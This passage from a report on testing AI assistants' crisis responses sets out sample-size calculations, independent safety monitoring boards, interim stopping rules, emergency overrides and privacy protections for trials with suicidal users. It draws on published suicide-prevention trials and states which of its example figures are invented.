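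About 95% returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Right after the chat, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up.

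Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the averages hid people who got worse. On short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of participants in each group got markedly worse, at similar rates whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. Without the hobby group for comparison, readers might have blamed the advice for these declines.

These results matter for crisis design because one short chat can influence what people say they do for weeks, even when it does nothing for their wellbeing. Every group talked to the model, so the trial can't show whether talking to it was better than not talking to it. Participants reported for themselves whether they followed the advice, and they may have wanted to please the researchers. The trial also provides little evidence about vulnerable users, long relationships with a chatbot, or a product without the extra filter.

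It was also too small to rule out rare harms. If a response badly hurt one volunteer in 10,000, a trial of this size would contain no such case about four times out of five.

The mild-distress stage could enrol people who report stress or low mood but no suicidal thoughts. *Optimizing an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Microintervention Via a Mobile App* sets out micro-randomized trials with distressed students and people with bipolar disorder. Another protocol, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, starts with a four-week, two-arm trial for people with chronic pain who use the chatbot Wysa. This trial is mainly meant to measure how often the conditions for each prompt occur and whether people respond, so that the results can be used to plan a longer trial. A deployer could likewise use the mild-distress stage to measure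 how many people refuse a suggestion, abandon an exchange or ignore a follow-up message.

A response that passes one stage may still be unsafe at the next, as the skills training results in the Simon trial suggest. The early stages are useful mainly for rejecting bad responses. The first test with users in crisis should therefore compare two very similar versions, such as two wordings of the same referral.

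### How many people a test needs

Luettgau and colleagues based their sample size on similar studies rather than a formal calculation. A crisis test should calculate its sample size formally. If the test is too small, it exposes people to risk without producing a reliable answer. If it is too large, more people than necessary get the worse response.

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one of a given size (the power). For two equal arms in which a share *p*₁ and a share *p*₂ of people have the outcome, the number needed in each arm is approximately:

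*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and represent the significance level and the power. Their sum squared is about 7.85. The second bracket measures how much the outcome varies between people. The last term, the difference the test is meant to detect, matters most because halving it roughly quadruples the required number of users.

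Among those who answered on Koko, 39.8% in one arm and 48.9% in the other had used a crisis resource. With these rates, the second bracket is 0.489 and the squared difference is 0.00828, so *n* is about 465. The other rates in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Rates compared | People with a known outcome, per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reported use of a crisis resource | 39.8% and 48.9% | 465 |
| Suicidal thoughts the next day | 40% and 36% | 2,300 |
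| Completed conversation with a helpline | 3.6% and 4.8% | 4,400 |
| Suicide attempt | 0.5% and 0.4% | 70,000 |
| Death by suicide | 0.020% and 0.016% | 1.8 million |

If 41.3% of users answer the follow-up, as on Koko, getting the 465 answers needed in each arm requires about 1,125 flagged users per arm. If the software flags 4% of new users, that takes about 28,000 sign-ups per arm, or 56,000 in all. Koko's 652 answers gave it only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported. Recruiting more people can provide enough answers, but it doesn't remove the bias from missing ones.

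A trial that measures a symptom score needs fewer people than one that counts rare events. The planned sample in the Australian trial *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* was 285 people per arm, enough to detect a modest change in suicidal thoughts (0.3 standard deviations) even if 30% dropped out. Trials that count suicide attempts also need fewer people when attempts are common among participants. The Swiss trial in *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide* enrolled people who had just attempted suicide. Its planned sample was 116 people in total, based on the expectation that 30% of the control group and 15% of the treated group would attempt suicide again. The formula above gives about 118 per arm, so 116 in total may have been too few, but both numbers are far below 70,000.

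The trial's designers also have to decide how small a difference it should be able to detect. The plan for the Simon trial, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, records that health system representatives were unlikely to adopt an outreach programme unless it cut the risk of an attempt from about 4% to 3%. The researchers therefore planned for 6,500 patients per arm. Outreach needs staff, but a new sentence in an assistant's reply costs almost nothing, so a much smaller benefit would justify it, though detecting that benefit would take a larger trial.

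### Small companies and shared trials

The largest deployers could recruit enough users to measure effects on suicide attempts. The test would need known outcomes for 140,000 participants, which means recruiting about 340,000 at a 41.3% response rate. With only the roughly 13,500 weekly volunteers estimated earlier for ChatGPT, recruitment would take at least 25 weeks, and longer if many of them were the same people returning.

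A small company with 500 newly flagged users a month could repeat the Koko trial in four and a half months and compare completed helpline conversations in about a year and a half. A trial comparing suicide attempts would take 23 years, even if the company learned what happened to every participant. Running that trial for only two months would be worse than not running it, because each arm would be expected to have only two or three attempts, and a company could present so few attempts as evidence that its new response is safe.

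Small companies can test more common outcomes, adopt responses that larger trials have supported, or pool their users. Ten companies of this size could finish the helpline comparison in under two months and the trial on attempts in a little over two years. They would have to agree beforehand on the arms, the outcome and who may take part. Each should randomize its own users, and the analyst should compare the arms within each company before combining the results, for the same reason as with model versions. Using the same fixed text for the tested part would keep the intervention the same across the companies' different models.

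A national crisis line would be a good partner, since it could count conversations for every company using the same definition. The companies would need to share only totals, which should ease some of their worries about competition and lawsuits. If the effect varies a lot between products, though, the average may not describe the effect in any one of them well.

Deaths would be harder to study, even in a pooled trial. The trial would need 3.6 million participants, and at the rates in the table, its result would depend on about 360 deaths in one arm and 290 in the other. The researchers would also have to identify participants well enough to match them with death registers, which is a lot to ask of people who may have written to a chatbot because they didn't want anyone to know.

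## How should users be protected while a test runs?

A review board approves a test before anyone knows which response will turn out better. Somebody therefore has to check the results during the test, soon enough to stop the use of a response that is hurting people. In medical trials, a data and safety monitoring board does this. Its members are outside experts who examine the results at intervals and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

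### A board with power over the product team

FDA rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research, according to the law firm Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), so for most deployers, setting one up would be voluntary. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues argue in *Principles and procedures for data and safety monitoring in pragmatic clinical trials* (2019) that some trials need less than a full committee. An independent safety officer can check that staff respond properly to people in danger, because this doesn't involve comparing the trial's arms. But if anyone compares the arms before the trial ends, a committee should generally do it and keep the results from the study team.

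Only the board and one statistician outside the product team should see results by arm. Engineers who see them may want to release the new response right away if it is ahead, or adjust its wording if it is behind. Keeping the results secret would take some effort at a software company, because A/B tools usually show running results to the product team.

Suicide trials tend to staff these boards mostly with clinicians. The board for the Australian trial of online self-help had two psychiatrists and a suicidologist, according to the trial's plan, *Reducing suicidal thoughts in the Australian general population through web-based self-help*. They were to receive monthly reports and be told of any adverse event within 72 hours. The plan for *Group Post-Admission Cognitive Therapy for Suicidality vs Individual Supportive Therapy*, a trial on preventing repeat attempts, specifies two psychiatrists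 and a methodologist, none employed by the sponsor.

The board overseeing a test of an assistant also needs a statistician who has monitored trials before, and someone who knows product logs well enough to recognise when a broken link has caused a drop in helpline contacts. At least two members should have been suicidal themselves. They may notice that a reply the clinicians find caring sounds dismissive, and with two of them, neither has to speak for everyone. Hayes (2024) reports in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* that patient representation and conflicts of interest both came up when the FDA asked for comments on draft guidance about these boards. Members should hold no shares in the assistant's deployer or its rivals.

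*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) sensibly recommends that boards treat statistical limits as guides and weigh them against everything else they know. In medicine the board normally only advises, but a hospital that ignored its board would have to answer to funders and regulators. A company testing its own product with its own money might answer to nobody, so the deployer's contract should let the board pause an arm itself, using a switch that engineers have tested beforehand. The product team should also be able to pause the test, for instance after a technical fault, but should need the board's agreement to restart it.

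### How often can the board look?

If two responses are equally good, checking the results at five evenly spaced points instead of once, with the usual 5% threshold each time, raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 14%. Ciolino and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated trial in which both arms had the same true success rate of 30%. With 142 people in each arm, the difference was not significant. With one more person in each arm, there were 45 successes against 29, and the *p*-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the arms were equal) was 0.042. A team that stopped at that point would have reported an effect that did not exist. By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 people, but *p* had risen to 0.212.

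The usual remedy is to require much stronger evidence early on. The O'Brien-Fleming limits do this while keeping the overall risk of a false finding at 5%. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one early look under these limits raised the maximum sample size by no more than 3.8%. The benefit limits in the table come from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, and the harm limit is one a deployer could reasonably choose.

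| Look | Share of planned data | Stop for benefit if *p* is below | Pause for harm if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.000005 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0013 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.0085 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0228 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

The limit for harm is looser because a false alarm about harm is less serious than a false finding of benefit. The first delays a response not yet known to be better, while users keep getting the current one, but the second would send an unproven response to everyone. About half of the 14% of false alarms would point towards harm, so this limit would wrongly pause about 7% of new responses that are no worse than the old.

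Stopping early for benefit also exaggerates the estimated benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the limit when chance has inflated its results. In a simulation from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53.

Some researchers require stronger evidence before concluding that an intervention is causing harm. *An intervention to reduce stigma and improve management of depression*, a trial with adolescents that also aims to lower suicide risk, sets the threshold for strong evidence of early harm at a *p*-value below 0.0027. This protects a promising programme from a chance run of bad results. The argument is weaker for a chatbot reply, because a deployer can switch it off or restore it within minutes.

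In the Simon trial of outreach to suicidal outpatients, the interim analyses checked only for harm. The trial's plan, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, explains that stopping early for benefit would only have returned everyone to usual care. The statistician compared suicide attempts three times a year, and no one else on the team saw the results. Despite these checks, the trial completed its enrolment, and the harm from skills training was only just significant at the end. With half as many cases of self-harm, the same hazard ratio would not have been significant even at the 5% level. A monitoring board can detect a large harm early, but it will often miss a modest one until most people have taken part.

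### An interim look

Suppose a deployer compares its current way of handling a refused referral with a new one. The main outcome is suicidal thoughts the next day. The deployer plans to collect answers from 2,500 users in each arm, and the board will look at the data five times. At the second look, with 1,000 answers per arm, 400 users in the current arm (40.0%) and 445 in the new arm (44.5%) report suicidal thoughts.

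The *p*-value is about 0.04, so the result crosses the limit for harm and the board pauses the new arm. It then checks whether the same share of users answered in both arms, since missing answers could produce this gap. It also compares completed helpline contacts and has clinicians read a sample of conversations. If the other evidence also suggests harm, the board ends the test. If the gap is real, continuing to 2,500 answers per arm would leave about 68 more people with suicidal thoughts, counting only those who answer.

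Suppose instead that the new arm had done better by the same margin, with 355 people reporting suicidal thoughts. The *p*-value would again be about 0.04, but the test would continue, because the limit for benefit at this look is 0.0013. The number of people reporting suicidal thoughts would have to fall to 330 for the result to cross that limit.

The board might also end a test that can no longer answer its question, for example because too few users reply to the follow-up. Ciolino and colleagues write that researchers typically consider stopping when the chance of a significant final result falls below 10% or 20%.

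### Why the board can't wait for deaths

Deaths are too rare to serve as the only trigger. If 0.02% of users in the current arm die by suicide during follow-up, tests with 2,500 people per arm would average half a death in that arm. Even if the new response doubled the risk, more than a third of such tests would have no deaths in the new arm. News of deaths and attempts also arrives late. In the Simon trial, the researchers expected records of an attempt to take three months or more to reach them.

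Small trials can stop after a single suicide attempt. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, the plan for a four-week trial with elite athletes, suspends the whole trial if one occurs. In *Sequential bilateral accelerated theta burst stimulation in adolescents with suicidal ideation*, a brain stimulation trial, one attempt during the two weeks of treatment halts enrolment. The researchers set no such rule for the following year because they expect attempts among these patients whatever effect the treatment has.

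A deployer could adopt the single-event rule for early stages, when the volunteers are not in crisis. In a large test on suicidal users, the same rule would end the test almost at once, before anyone could learn anything about the response. The Simon researchers expected several hundred attempts, and reviewing any one of them could not have shown whether the trial had caused it. Someone should still read the conversation behind every known death or attempt, because it may contain a fault that can be recognized without statistics. A single reply that encourages suicide, or a helpline number that doesn't work, is enough reason to stop an arm that day.

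For everything else, the board must rely on earlier and more common signs, such as next-day suicidal thoughts, completed helpline contacts and users who say the response made things worse. It should be careful with harms it learns of only through the assistant. Simon and colleagues refused to compare the attempts that their staff happened to learn of, because staff were often in touch with one arm and never with the control arm. Users will likewise report more danger to an assistant that keeps them talking, even if it causes none of it.

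### When a participant is about to act

In the Simon trial, a message that revealed a plan and an intention to die led staff to try to reach the person immediately and arrange care, on the same day if necessary. This could blur the difference between the two programmes, but Simon and colleagues put the duty to the participant above the duty to the protocol. In a test of an assistant, the same principle could work like this:

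1. The assistant drops the assigned response and gives the same emergency reply in both arms. It urges the user to call the emergency number and offers a direct connection to a crisis line.
2. A trained reviewer, who doesn't know which arm the user is in, reads the conversation within minutes.
3. If the danger looks real, the reviewer joins the chat or phones the user, and may alert a contact whom the user has named.
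4. The reviewer calls emergency services only if the user's life is in immediate danger, the location is reliable and nothing less has worked.

After an override, the analyst still counts the user in the assigned arm. The deployer has to accept that frequent overrides will make the arms more alike and hide part of any difference between them.

Practice in suicide research is less consistent than this. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a panel of 24 experts on studies that question suicidal people through their phones. About 94% agreed that researchers should contact anyone who gives a high-risk answer, within 12 to 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Yet a review of 59 such studies found that only 58% monitored answers and intervened. The ResourceBot study told participants that nobody was watching their answers in real time.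 Reasons for such a policy include cost and the risk that people may hide suicidal thoughts if they know a phone call will follow. Even 12 hours is far too long to wait when someone has told an assistant that they are about to act.

The experts made an exception for anonymous studies, where researchers have nobody to call. The French trial on Facebook Messenger has nearly the same problem. Morgiève and colleagues write that its clinicians don't at first know who they are talking to, which limits what they can do in an emergency, so the clinicians try to gain enough trust to move the conversation to the phone. The trial's software puts the most suicidal people near the front of the queue, and outside working hours the service directs participants to 3114, the national suicide prevention helpline. The protocol has no procedure for sending the police. Unlike this service, an AI assistant answers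 all night, so its deployer would have to employ reviewers all night too, or enrol nobody during those hours and learn nothing about the people who write then.

Sending the police can save someone who has already taken an overdose, but officers have injured and killed people in mental health crises, particularly in the United States. A visit can also lead to a forced hospital stay or reveal the crisis to a violent partner. If the location was guessed from an internet connection, officers may go to the wrong house. Where a mobile team of mental health workers exists, it is usually a better choice.

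Fear of such consequences also keeps people from talking. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for support. Fear of what might happen if they told a professional was one reason for 21.3% of them. One respondent was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital stay. Asked to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves, 21.8% put an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% put it last. People at higher risk had a weaker preference for crisis resources and handoffs over continued conversation. This suggests that the people an unwanted handoff is meant to protect will resist it most, though it doesn't prove that a handoff is wrong for them, since what people prefer in a survey may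 not be what keeps them alive. The deployer should therefore tell users before the test when a person may read their messages and whom that person may call.

### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

Most outcome measures in a crisis test depend on asking people about suicide, and reviewers worry that asking is itself dangerous. In a 2015 survey cited in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might worsen suicide risk.

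The evidence mostly suggests that asking people about suicide does not harm them. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble et al., 2014) reviewed 13 papers, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. The best test was a controlled study of more than 2,300 high-school students, in which those who had answered questions about suicide were no more distressed two days later than those who had not. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm.

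In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) pooled 18 studies. After people were exposed to suicide-related questions or material, their suicidal thoughts fell slightly (0.13 standard deviations) and their odds of suicidal behaviour were lower (odds ratio 0.71). Part of that fall may be ordinary recovery, since at least some of the comparisons tracked the same people over time. A later meta-analysis by Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who were not. It found no significant effect in either direction, and the researchers still wanted more trials with a low risk of bias. The two reviews probably share many of the same studies, so they are not independent evidence.

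An average can hide people who react badly. In a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts, described by Dazzi and colleagues, suicidal feelings rose during 16.4% of assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%. For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had answered repeated phone surveys. Some said that a prompt had occasionally set off suicidal thoughts or made them stronger, though the researchers found no evidence that it had led anyone to act on them.

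*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out that a participant will die by suicide after a study that asks about it. This is true, but it is also true of people whom researchers never ask. A board should allow the questions, keep them few, let users skip them and show a way to get help beside them. It should not treat the safety of the questions as evidence that the AI's responses are safe.

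### Who may read the conversations

Protecting people in danger means that some strangers will read what they wrote. In the French trial, only authorised clinicians can open individual records, using accounts with two-factor authentication, and the researchers receive anonymised data. The files are stored on a hospital server. But Morgiève and colleagues cannot control what Meta does with messages sent through Messenger. The French data protection authority weighed this risk against the danger to participants' lives and allowed the trial. The clinicians move to the phone early, partly because of this risk.

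A deployer testing an assistant has both Meta's role and the researchers', so it has to create the separation itself. Emergency reviewers need the whole conversation, while clinicians who grade a sample need the text without names or account details. The monitoring board needs totals and a few selected cases. Advertising, sales and user growth staff need none of this data. The deployer should record every time someone opens a transcript.

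Transcripts can reveal who a user is even after names are deleted. If a user mentions being a nurse in a small town whose brother drowned last summer, any neighbour could identify them. The deployer can publish a table of outcomes for each arm of the test, with ages in broad bands, but it should not publish transcripts or use them to train models without separate permission.

A crisis service that treats its users' data lightly can cause a scandal, as Crisis Text Line did. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message. In January 2022, Politico reported that it had been sharing data from those conversations with Loris, a for-profit company that sold customer service software. Crisis Text Line had helped to create Loris and held a stake in it. The nonprofit said it had removed identifying details, and users had accepted terms that disclosed data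 sharing, but it ended the arrangement three days after the report.

Many critics thought it wrong to use messages from people seeking help in a crisis to improve sales calls and complaints handling, whether or not the senders could be identified. Defenders could say that the income might have paid for more counselling and that no texter was known to have been identified. A deployer should expect the same criticism if it uses transcripts from a crisis test to improve its shopping assistant. Before the test, the deployer should promise to use the transcripts only for the test and users' safety, and set a date for deleting them.

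### After the last user

When one arm proves worse, the deployer should immediately move its users to the better response, including those who return months later with the old setting still on their account. It should also keep monitoring them. Ciolino and colleagues describe an Alzheimer's drug trial that stopped because of signs of liver damage. The researchers ended the doses immediately but followed participants for another six months to see whether the problems lasted. People who got a harmful crisis response deserve at least a similar check, with an offer of help.

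If the test finds no clear difference, the deployer may choose either response, but it shouldn't advertise them as equally safe unless the confidence interval excludes any harm that would matter.

To keep its reporting honest, the deployer should preregister the test by publishing the arms, main outcome, sample size and stopping limits in a public registry before the first user takes part. Otherwise, a company whose new response fails to increase helpline contacts can search twenty other measures for one that improved and present it as the purpose of the test. A registry also keeps a record of tests that never produce a paper, though the record is less informative if it omits the reason, as with the RallyPoint trial that ended after 29 participants.

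The deployer should publish any result, especially one that shows harm, because other companies may be using a similar response. Clinicians would not know that a brief online skills course may increase self-harm if the Simon team had not published an unwelcome result. The team had also promised in its plan to release an anonymised dataset with the main findings. Such openness is not the norm even in medicine. According to The Mental Elf, trials of psychological therapy for depression often exclude suicidal people and rarely report effects on suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A company has more to lose from bad news than a university does, so its contract with outside researchers should give them the data and the right to publish by a fixed date without its approval.
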